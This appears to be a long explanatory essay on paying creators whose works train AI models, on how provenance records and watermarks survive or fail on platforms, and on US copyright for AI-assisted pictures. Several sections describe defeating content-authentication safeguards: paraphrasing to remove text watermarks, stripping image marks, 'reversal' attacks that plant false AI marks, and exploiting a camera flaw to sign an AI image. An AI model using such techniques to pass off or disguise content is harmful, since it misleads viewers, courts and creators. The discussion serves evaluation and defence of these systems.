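*EKILA* (Balan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how payment might work. In its simplest version, every training picture carries a C2PA manifest with its creator's name and cryptocurrency wallet address. The model's manifest lists the training pictures, and each generated picture's manifest lists the model, so software can trace an output back to the creators of the training pictures. Balan and colleagues built a working example with 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Because pictures can change owners, a fuller version looks up the current owner in a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The creator also sets the terms of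 use and a basic royalty there.

With millions of training pictures, paying everyone for every output is impractical, so EKILA looks for the closest matches. It cuts the generated picture into 21 overlapping patches of different sizes, including the whole picture, and searches for similar patches in the training set. A neural network then gives each match a score between 0 and 1. Only the part of the score above 0.7 counts:

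weight = score − 0.7, or 0 if the score is lower

share = weight / sum of all the weights

The software does this for every patch and adds up each picture's shares to scale the royalty.

In a test with 40 generated pictures and ten million training pictures from LAION, EKILA's top match was correct 83% of the time, compared with 56% for CLIP. A match counted as correct if paid crowdworkers judged the two pictures visually similar, so the test measures how well EKILA finds resemblance. Balan and colleagues acknowledge that they treat resemblance as a good approximation of causation, but later results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximation is rough.

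### One dollar, three works

Suppose the illustrator pays a dollar for her generated picture, and the whole dollar goes to the owners of three training works. The first is a painting of a woman at a window, the second is a close copy of it by a different painter, and the third is a still life of lamplight shining through glass, a rare subject in the training set. The figures below are invented, and the resemblance score covers the whole picture, not the smaller patches.

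| Training work | Match score | Weight above 0.7 | Share by resemblance | Fall in log-probability without it | Share by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at a window | 0.95 | 0.25 | 50 cents | 2 | 20 cents |
| Copy of that painting | 0.90 | 0.20 | 40 cents | 2 | 20 cents |
| Lamplit still life | 0.75 | 0.05 | 10 cents | 6 | 60 cents |

Under EKILA's rule, the two window paintings earn 90 cents because they look like the cover. They earn only 40 cents if the developer instead measures credit by removing one work at a time, because the model can still learn from one painting when the other is removed. The still life looks much less like the cover, but its share rises sixfold because the model has few other pictures from which to learn how to light the window.

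Small changes to the rules also affect how much each owner is paid. If EKILA's threshold were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the owner of the still life would get about 19 cents by resemblance instead of 10. If one gallery owned both window paintings and the developer removed them together, the log-probability might fall by 9. The gallery would then get 60 cents and the owner of the still life 40, even though the pictures and the model are the same.

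A method can also rank the works correctly and still produce the wrong payments. If a poor estimate gave falls of 1, 1 and 18, the still life would still rank first, but its share would be 90 cents. Dividing by the total cancels an error of scale that affects all the works equally. A contract that pays a set rate per unit of score doesn't cancel that error, so the thousandfold difference that Zhang and colleagues found would change the payments by the same factor.

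### Royalty or flat fee

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the form of the contract should depend on how well the platform can measure each artist's contribution. Their recommended royalty rate is

royalty rate = I / α

where *I* is the amount by which the artist's true contribution rises, on average, when the measured score rises by one unit. With purely random errors, it lies between 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The other term, *α*, represents how much the artist dislikes irregular income. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment.

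For a typical artist in the audio test, the true variation in contribution was about a twentieth as large as the noise, which gives an *I* of about 0.05. With *α* at 2, the royalty rate is about 2.4%, so the artist would receive nearly all of the payment as a fixed fee. If the true variation were as large as the noise, the rate would be 25%. At most one of the 22 artists had a score precise enough to make a royalty better than a fixed fee for both the artist and the platform, and none of the 100 in the second experiment did. Flat fees are already normal when music companies license their catalogues for training.

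The formula includes a value judgement that payment should follow contribution for its own sake. In the same economic model, a platform that cared only about profit would always choose the flat fee, however precise the scores, because it would have to pay artists extra to accept the risk of an irregular royalty. The royalty becomes worthwhile only if somebody, such as a regulator, makes that value judgement.

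### Wider systems, and payment by access

*Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) sets out a general plan for licensing training data in three phases. The authenticity phase identifies a work and checks its history. The rights phase records, in a form software can read, who owns the work and on what terms others may train on it. The compensation phase pays the owner, by a fee for each use or by attribution. The plan responds to AI developers who say they can't ask permission for billions of works. If software could read the terms and pay automatically, asking first would be more practical.

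Much of the plan still has to be built. Balan and colleagues compared seven existing systems with it and found that none fully covered all three phases. Only EKILA divided payment among training works according to how closely they matched an output. Identifying works is also a problem, because in a collection of five billion there is an even chance that at least two will have the same 64-bit fingerprint. A later version of *Content ARCs* describes causal attribution across billions of items as an open research challenge.

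Panchigar, Rush and Canabarro (2026), in *Sovereign Context Protocol*, avoid the problem by measuring access instead of influence. Their system stands between language models and a library of creators' work. Whenever a model requests an article, the server writes a log entry with the requester's identity, the article and the licence terms, and it refuses the request if it cannot write the entry. At the end of each period, revenue is divided by a simple rule:

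creator's share = revenue × creator's weight / sum of all weights

Each request increases the creator's weight by the size of the response in bytes, multiplied by a factor for the type of request. Fetching an article counts for much more than looking up a profile.

Creators can check their shares against the log more easily than they could check shares based on an influence score. But the log proves only that a work was delivered to the model. If a model fetches an 8,000-byte essay and a 2,000-byte recipe and bases its answer entirely on the recipe, the essayist still receives 80% of the money. The system also cannot account for works that a developer copied by other means. The prototype handles only text, and Panchigar and colleagues tested its speed on about 120 invented items from ten invented creators.

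Music researchers have proposed similar records for generators that build on existing recordings. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), influence scores can support claims about training, searches for similar tracks can support claims about copying, and input records show which music a particular generation used. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes a generator that logs every recording it receives as input, combined with a check for training tracks that appear in the output but not in the log. It concludes that neither the log nor the check gives a full account of training influence or of what creators are owed.

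Some companies had begun paying contributors by the time *Content ARCs* appeared. According to Balan and colleagues, Bria, which trains its models on licensed content, pays contributors both for training and when its models generate something, based on a score for their data's influence. ProRata pays for each use. Both companies keep their attribution methods private. Getty and other stock libraries claim to compensate the creators whose work trained their generators, but disclose little about how they calculate the payments. Contributors to these schemes may receive money, but they can't check whether their share reflects their work's influence.

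### When influence is spread thin

Critics object that millions of works each contribute a tiny amount to a large model's output, so a list of the top contributors is misleading. The removal tests lend this some support. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, removing the top 4,000 pictures instead of the top 500 only tripled the excess loss for the best method, but this still means that the additional 3,500 pictures together mattered more than the first 500. Wang and colleagues admit that their fast search keeps only the order of the pictures and discards information about how widely the influence is spread.

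The sums are also discouragingly small. If a service charged ten cents for a picture and split all of it equally among 400 million training pictures, an artist who owned 1,000 of them would earn a dollar after four million sales.

One reply is to measure the influence of groups of works. A whole style or catalogue may have a detectable effect even when a single painting does not, which is why Murata and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues work with groups. But their results show that even group scores are often wrong. Another reply is to separate payment from tracing. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* points out that if developers disclosed which works they had trained on, people could consider compensation for that use on its own. A flat fee for inclusion would need a reliable list of works but no influence scores. It seems the sounder basis for payment for large general models at present,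 although it would pay the same for a work that shaped thousands of outputs as for one that shaped none.

Resemblance is an unreliable guide to which works a model used. An AI-generated cover may look like a painting that was never in the training set, because both follow an older tradition, and it may depend on a still life that looks nothing like it. Defenders of similarity search can answer that artists often object to the resemblance itself, since a picture that passes for an illustrator's work can take commissions from her regardless of what the model learned from. That complaint is reasonable, but it is about competition, so a payment scheme based on it should not describe the money as a share of what the training data contributed.

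Tracing is more reliable when the number of works is small. Users can adapt an image model to a new subject with a handful of pictures, and Balan and colleagues applied EKILA to a model adapted with nine photographs of one species of fish. With so few candidates, a developer could repeat the adaptation nine times, leaving out a different photograph each time, and compare the results directly.

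## Whether records survive and can be believed

A dispute over the illustrator's cover might start years after she finished it, when most copies in circulation are screenshots and reposts. The manifests, the generator's watermark, her own evidence and any list of training works will help only if they still exist and people have good reason to believe them.

### Signed metadata on social platforms

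For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora, confirmed that it carried a Content Credential and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open.

Two larger audits by the online publication Indicator give an idea of how often platforms fail to label AI-generated media. In 2025 it put up 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169, about a third. In 2026 it posted more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of theirs, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Some of the fault lay with the generators. Meta, which is on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to add Content Credentials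 to files from its own AI tool.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of generators on 21 September 2026. They made 17 files with ten tools, uploaded them to four platforms and looked for automatic labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the files contained standard machine-readable signals.

| Platform | Files uploaded | Files labelled |
|---|---|---|
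| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube (videos only) | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| All | 59 | 36 (61%) |

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms often treated the same file differently. Instagram and X labelled everything from OpenAI's generators. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of it, although both say they read C2PA metadata and OpenAI's files carried it. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still find. TikTok consistently attached a new signed record, but it recorded only TikTok's own label.

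These figures come from one account and a small set of files, and labelling has clearly improved since 2025. Even so, a label contains much less information than a provenance record. A platform can read the illustrator's manifests, tell viewers that AI was involved and discard the rest, including the entry for the repainted face. YouTube says it adds a disclosure if Content Credentials show that the entire video is AI-made, so a documentary in which a model replaced one face would have to be labelled some other way.

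Supporters of the full record therefore lose the most when platforms strip metadata. Supporters of the minimal mark get part of what they want, since many viewers learn that AI was involved. The illustrator still has her own evidence, although an identity assertion disappears with the manifest that contains it. Payment schemes such as EKILA are harmed earlier, because if a developer collects training pictures from social platforms, the manifests with the painters' names and wallet addresses will usually be missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly concludes that a manifest is evidence of provenance when present, but that its absence shows nothing.

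Platforms label AI-generated content less reliably in real posts than in test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and examined 500 by hand. Among 400 found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that viewers could mistake for genuine. Only 14 had a platform label. Some creators may have removed the signals, and others may have used tools that never added any.

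### Watermarks and fingerprints in pictures

A good image watermark survives ordinary handling much better. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Pixel Seal program to hide a 256-bit mark in each of 500 generated pictures. They then made three altered copies of each picture: a compressed JPEG, a 10% crop enlarged to the original size, and an imitation of a screenshot that had passed through social media. A picture counted as marked if the detector read at least three-quarters of the bits correctly. A checking procedure that relied on this result classified all 1,500 altered copies correctly, so the detector must have found the mark in every one.

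The threshold also makes false alarms unlikely. It requires 192 matching bits, eight standard deviations above the number expected by chance. If the bits behave like coin tosses, an unmarked picture would reach the threshold less than once in a trillion attempts. Real detectors may produce false alarms more often than this, but the margin is large.

Nemecek and colleagues report that the winners of a 2024 research competition deliberately removed various invisible watermarks while keeping the images in good condition, and that other researchers have proved that a broad class of such watermarks is removable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares watermarks and metadata to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are still useful even though people can tamper with or remove them.

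An attacker may also want to make a genuine picture look artificial. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, call these "reversal" attacks and warn that they can make real media look artificial or artificial media look real. A politician caught misbehaving on camera, for example, could use a false AI mark to discredit the picture. Supporters of the minimal mark should worry more about false marks than about removal, because a missing mark proves nothing, whereas readers will tend to believe one that is there.

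Young and colleagues rule out fingerprints as a basis for high-confidence results and expect them to be expensive at scale. They recommend fingerprints for investigators who examine important cases by hand. These limits are a problem for anyone who wants to identify training works automatically and pay their owners. The illustrator could still use a fingerprint to find copies of her cover, because she would check each match herself.

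### Watermarks in text

Text marks are much weaker than image marks. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 500 prompts and set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector identified 39% of marked 200-token passages and between 56% and 59% of marked 400-token passages.

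For computer code, the detector barely beat guessing. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked sample, it would score the watermarked one higher about 55–57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Over a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so few real choices about what to write.

Mistral's figures for its own scheme look far better, but the company ran those tests itself, on a different method. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the keyed bits, and one trained on examples might find more. However, according to *TextSeal* (2026), SynthID-Text's trained detector does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, which matters when a positive result amounts to an accusation. *EntroBench* compares eight text watermarks on seven tasks and finds that they perform unevenly when the amount of choice in the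 text changes. A single detection rate for "text" is therefore of little use to a publisher who wants to know how a detector will treat poems or contracts.

Rewording a text weakens its watermark. *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten text watermarks against twelve kinds of alteration. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports that, in that study, moderate paraphrasing cut detection of SynthID-Text from 99.8% to 49.8%, and a single rewrite by a stronger model cut detection to below 30% for every watermarking method.

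Tamim and Khan's own results are more dramatic but less informative. They found that 58 of 59 paraphrases of detected SynthID texts no longer triggered the detector. However, all 59 paraphrases came from just six texts, because the detector had recognised only 6 of 30 marked texts before paraphrasing. It reported most of the other 24 as uncertain. The study is a good reason not to rely on an untested configuration in court, but it does not measure how Google's or Anthropic's systems perform.

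Better detectors can find some of the watermarks that standard ones miss after a text is paraphrased. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a standard detector found 42% of watermarked texts after one paraphrase, while an improved one found 84%, both at a 1% false-alarm rate.

Marks that carry a message, such as a user's ID, are harder to read reliably. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) reports that, in tests, two earlier methods flagged between 58% and 96% of unmarked texts as marked. Its own method flagged between 2% and 20%, but detected only 30–69% of marked texts. These error rates add a technical argument to the privacy argument for having text marks identify only the system.

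### How often a detected mark is wrong

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 submissions of about 200 tokens each, and 2% of them come from a model that uses SynthID-Text. At the rates Nemecek and colleagues measured for text, the detector would flag 78 of the 200 watermarked submissions (39%) and 98 of the other 9,800 (1%). More than half of the 176 flagged submissions would come from writers who did not use the model.

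If *p* is the share of texts with a mark, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

| Texts with a mark | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% (200 tokens) | 1% | 78 | 98 | 56% |
| 2% | 59% (400 tokens) | 1% | 118 | 98 | 45% |
| 20% | 39% (200 tokens) | 1% | 780 | 80 | 9% |
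| 2% | 93% (Mistral's tests) | 0.1% | 186 | 10 | 5% |

Longer texts help only a little, because the detector still flags 98 innocent writers. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% helps much more. A negative result is also only weak evidence that a text is unmarked. In the first row, 122 marked texts pass, so 1.2% of the texts that pass are marked, compared with 2% of all texts before the test.

The table would also count the novelist's translation as a correct flag, because the mark is there. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can measure how often current detectors flag human writing that a model has edited. When they wrote in September 2026, no provider had published how it calibrated its detector, though Mistral has since given its target rate.

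*Watermarking* (2026) proposes that providers set separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to a model and for wrongly clearing one. It also cautions that a good average on a benchmark does not guarantee a correct result for any individual text. A publisher with a flagged manuscript would therefore do better to ask the writer for drafts than to reject the manuscript, so the evidence that creators keep becomes more valuable.

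### When keys, cameras and checking tools fail

A signature either matches or it doesn't, so signed records avoid this kind of statistical error. But one security failure can discredit every record that a device has signed. In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack discovered a flaw and got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued, so photographers who had used the camera honestly also lost their proof. Nikon said the credentials on customers' pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance".

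Withdrawing a certificate helps only if readers' software checks for the withdrawal. The available checking tools did not do so by default. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report that months after the withdrawal, Adobe's tool still accepted the signature on Horshack's picture. Another conforming tool rejected it, and neither mentioned the withdrawal. C2PA makes the check optional to protect readers' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloading lists of withdrawn certificates would protect privacy better than online queries, but C2PA's rules forbid this.

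Their security analysis found other weaknesses. Someone could replace a manifest's time-stamp without detection, or change the location shown for a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature. They also found that the conformance programme relies largely on companies' reports about their own products. They advise against using C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of their suggested changes, but they say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. Adobe's *Content Credentials SDK* page, for its developer software kit, lists security updates in May and June 2026.

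Records can also fail without an attack. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's remedy is to add a trusted time-stamp to an old manifest, but someone has to do this before the certificate expires.

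The illustrator should therefore keep the separate time-stamp for her sketch, which does not depend on the manifest. Signers also differ in how well they can protect their keys. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera or recorder cannot provide high-confidence provenance unless its hardware includes a protected area for signing. A company that signs on its own secure servers can protect its keys more easily, so the entry for the generation step may be the most reliable part of the cover's history.

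### Human work with an AI label

People whose own work gets an AI label often have no way to challenge it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that 13 platforms say they label AI content automatically, but that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered an appeal for mislabelled human work. TikTok tells users they cannot remove an automatic label. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube creators can remove a label that comes from the company's own detection system, but not one that comes from a more reliable signal.

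Even experts can find it difficult to tell whether an AI label is correct. Five of the 500 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined had a platform's AI label, although the annotators had found no clear signs of AI after a long search. The platform may have mislabelled the posts, or the generator's output may have been too realistic for the annotators to detect.

Watermark detectors also make mistakes with human writing. In the experiment by Tamim and Khan, the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that another model had paraphrased. That model did not add a SynthID watermark, so the detector attributed the texts to the wrong system. The other two watermarks in the study produced no false alarms on 237 such texts.

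The illustrator would have no grounds for an appeal, because a model did generate most of her picture. She would need her manifests or her own files to show what she added.

### How viewers read labels

A label is useful only if people understand it. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise user studies with mixed results. Several found that labels help people recognise AI-generated content and can help counter misinformation. Users generally say they value labels and want them on all AI content. But other studies found that people are confused about what the labels mean. A label can also make people doubt a true claim that is paired with an AI-generated picture. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied deepfake videos that continue to influence viewers despite a warning.

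Labelling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. Viewers apparently assume that a platform has checked anything it hasn't labelled. In the upload test, 39% of the files had no label, so this assumption would often be wrong. If people come to expect a signed record on every genuine photograph, they may also dismiss genuine photographs taken with cameras that can't produce one. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results, or at least distinguish them clearly from weaker ones.

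There is also some evidence that people engage less with labelled posts. This gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI, a particular problem for systems that rely on their honesty. An illustrator who describes her use of AI in detail may lose readers to a competitor who says nothing.

These results suggest that a fuller record will need careful presentation, since many viewers already misread a two-word label. They don't show that a short label is better than a detailed one.

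### When carriers disagree

Engineers can reduce some of these problems by combining carriers. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends soft binding, with a watermark that readers can use to find a detailed manifest. Young and colleagues consider this a promising way to get high-confidence results if the signer created the manifest in a secure environment.

The combination also creates a new difficulty, because the two carriers can contradict each other. A signature check does not examine the pixels, and a watermark detector does not read the manifest. Nemecek and colleagues found no checking service in use that compared them. The possible results for a picture are:

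| Signed record | AI watermark | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, mentions AI | Found | The two agree that AI was involved |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | One of them is wrong or incomplete |
| Valid | Not found | Everything depends on the signer |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI was probably involved, but the history is unknown |
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Nothing |

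Nemecek and colleagues correctly sorted all 3,500 of their test pictures by checking both carriers together. However, they had prepared the pictures to fit clear categories, and the check can expose a contradiction but not explain it.

Suppose the illustrator had received the chosen picture through a messaging app that removed its manifest. Her painting program would record that she opened a file and painted on it, but could not record that a model had generated it. The watermark would remain, so the cover would look like the work of someone who wanted to hide the use of AI. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* rightly treats disagreement between the manifest and the watermark as a reason to investigate. Her sketch and the generator's log could clear her, but neither the manifest nor the watermark could alone.

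Combining text marks is harder because companies use different keys. About 190 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice by August 2026, but Nemecek and colleagues note that no shared detector exists. If one company's model drafts a report and another's rewrites it, a reader may have to test it with both companies' tools and still not learn which model drafted it and which rewrote it.

### Work that never had a record

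Many generators add no adequate mark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labelling. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can also leave the mark out, as Nemecek and colleagues did when they switched off Stable Diffusion XL's built-in watermark so that it would not interfere with their experiment. Even a company that marks its output may have exceptions. Anthropic warns that text from its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings.

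Signed records are also still rare for genuine material. Canon (2026) introduced a C2PA system for news organisations in May, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It supports two camera models. Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content in October. Most real photographs, like most fakes, will lack a signed record for years to come.

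Older work is the hardest case, especially for crediting training data. Most of the paintings and photographs in existing training sets predate C2PA, and their makers may have died or lost their files. If a painter signs a scan of a 1998 canvas in 2026, the time-stamp will prove only that the scan existed by 2026.

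## Whether a record of the making can establish copyright

Suppose the illustrator's record has none of these faults. Every signature passes verification, the dates are right, and the history includes each prompt, setting, rejected picture and brushstroke. A court or copyright registry would then have no reason to doubt her account of how she made the cover. It would still have to decide whether what she did amounts to authorship, and the answer depends on the country.

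### What the US Copyright Office counts as authorship

In the United States, copyright arises as soon as someone fixes an original work on paper or in a file. Registration is voluntary, but US authors generally need it before they can sue for infringement, and courts presume that a registered copyright is valid. The Copyright Office, the federal agency that examines applications, therefore has a large influence on which works are protected, although courts can overrule it.

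The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright protects what a person has expressed, even in a work that also contains AI-generated material, but not material whose expression no person sufficiently controlled. Expression is the particular form someone gives to an idea. A woman at a lit window is an idea that anyone may paint, but the tilt of her head and the pattern of shadows in one painting are expression.

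The Office does not think that prompts alone give users enough control with current tools. To show why, it asked Google's Gemini for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of lighting and style terms. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the detailed wooden setting in the prompt. The model filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

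The Office compares prompting to commissioning. A client who describes a picture to a painter is not its author, however detailed the description. American courts have made an exception where the person hired carries out instructions mechanically. In one case a man told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps, and the court held that he was the author because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The Office accepts that an AI system could one day work like that printer, but says today's systems do not.

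Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't help, in the Office's view, because each attempt only produces another chance result. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist* (1991) that copyright rewards originality, not hard work. Choosing the best result isn't enough either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one doesn't become its author.

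Some lawyers think this is too sweeping. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag have argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect her original conception should count as its author. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, objects to the Office's categorical rejection of prompting as a basis for authorship. The Office's point about varying results is weaker for generators that let users fix the seed, though repeatability is poor evidence of control, because a user can get the same picture twice without having decided what it would look like.

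The Office treats other human contributions more generously. It registered *Rose Enigma*, a picture that the artist Kris Kashtanova made by giving a model a hand-drawn illustration and a prompt. The registration covers the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the rosebuds, which were all recognisable in the output. It excludes the realistic depth, lighting and shadows, which came from the model. But the Office refused to register *Suryast*, for which the applicant gave a program his own photograph and asked for the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because he had too little control over the result.

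People can also claim copyright in what they do to a picture after generating it. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office protects changes to AI output, and the selection and arrangement of several outputs, if they are at least minimally creative. Its example is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kashtanova. The registration covers the text and the way Kashtanova selected and arranged the pictures, but not the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced. Using AI to remove a crowd from a scene or to suggest an outline does not affect the rights in the human work.

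### A picture with no human author

The leading American case concerned a picture for which nobody claimed any human contribution. Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named a program called the Creativity Machine as its sole author. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler’s Bid*, the application described the picture as "created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it, and Thaler sued.

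In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that a human being must be the author of a work in the first instance (Dunning, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection*). Much of its reasoning relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights can pass to a widow or children. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

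Thaler's claim failed because of his own account of how the work was made. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court would not consider this argument because he had told the Office the opposite. The case therefore did not settle how much a person has to contribute to be an author. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* identifies the next case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, as the one that may settle this.

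### The 624 prompts

Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art competition at a state fair in 2022. He applied to register its copyright that September, naming himself as the sole author and not mentioning AI. The Copyright Office learned about Midjourney from press coverage and asked him for details.

Jason Allen told the U.S. Copyright Office that he entered prompts at least 624 times and that Midjourney returned a grid of four pictures each time, according to the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). He said he picked one picture, used a feature to generate four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. Romano Law reports that he said the work took more than 100 hours.

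Allen refused to give the Copyright Office his prompts. He described in general terms their subject, tone, colour, composition and period, and said that disclosing the words would be like explaining a magic trick. The examiner agreed that his retouching had added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, lost two requests for reconsideration and sued in Colorado.

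IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) summarises Allen's case. He first argues that *Feist* requires only a spark of creativity, which his choices over more than 600 prompts easily provide. He also relies on an 1884 ruling in which the Supreme Court accepted the photographer Napoleon Sarony as the author of a portrait produced by a camera. Allen says that artists have always been able to claim unforeseen results, and that the Office is policing their methods. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* describes this as a charge of double standards, because photographers keep their copyright even when chance decides much of the picture. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Allen answers the dice comparison by saying his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he already had in mind.

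The Office says that the creativity in the generated part of the picture was not Allen's. Sarony posed his sitter, chose the costume and arranged the light, and nothing in Allen's description is comparable. A photographer's copyright also covers only what the photographer contributed. In one case, the court held that it did not extend to the pose of a father carrying his daughter, their clothes or the church behind them.

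The Office also argues that needing 624 prompts shows he wasn't determining what the system drew. It found no evidence that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last, and says he could only accept or reject each picture as a whole. That last claim doesn't fully fit the variations feature, which did build on a picture he had chosen, although he still couldn't decide how the new versions would differ. The Office supports its argument with other people's prompts, such as "Celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl jugs with different shapes, shades and eyes.

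Under the legal tests as American courts have applied them so far, the Office has the stronger argument about the generated picture. Its position still has an odd result, since a tourist who photographs a sunset gets a copyright, though a narrow one, while a person who spends 100 hours prompting gets none in what the model produces. The Office can explain the difference by pointing to the tourist's choice of angle and moment, though the tourist may have made that choice in a second.

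The ruling may also be narrower than expected. The court reviews the Office's decision on the material the Office had, so prompts that Allen withheld cannot help him. It will defer to the Office's factual findings if the evidence reasonably supports them. The Office says that a win for Allen would require it to reconsider his application, not to register the work. It also notes that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025 that let users change a picture step by step in plain language. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

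### A registration that relied on process evidence

Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, began *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by generating a picture from a prompt. He then changed it by inpainting, in which the user marks an area and the model regenerates only that part. He chose among several versions of each area. All the material in the final picture came from a model.

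The Office refused the application in August 2024 and registered the picture on 30 January 2025, the day after it released its report. Invoke (2025) says it recorded every decision and used the record to show that the picture was a work of human authorship. According to Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*, the Office reversed its decision after reviewing a video of the process. The finished picture alone would not have been enough, since it doesn't show which areas Keirsey marked or what he rejected.

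The Office registered the selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated material. Invoke did not claim the individual inpainted pieces. Copying the whole composition might infringe the copyright, but copying a single piece probably would not. The registration, which Invoke calls a landmark, is one agency's decision on one application, and a court could still find that the picture doesn't qualify for copyright.

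Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, reports that Keirsey took only ten minutes to get from the initial picture to the final one, against the 100 hours that Allen says he spent. The comparison shows that effort counts for little. A good record wasn't the only difference between the cases, however, because Keirsey also made a much narrower claim and Allen refused to limit his.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) accepts that inpainting gives users more direct control but objects to treating it differently from ordinary prompts. It argues that the test should be whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means. The objection has some force, since an inpainting user also types words and waits for a result. But unlike someone who accepts or rejects entire pictures,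 the inpainting user arranges the image by deciding where each new element goes and what stays, and those decisions are visible in the result.

Invoke announced the registration together with a tool for keeping provenance records, which was meant to let its customers make similar claims. The company therefore has a commercial interest in people believing that such records win cases.

### The book cover under American rules

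The Office would probably break the illustrator's cover down as follows:

| Step | Likely treatment | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the sketch | Protected as her own drawing | Sketch with an early time-stamp |
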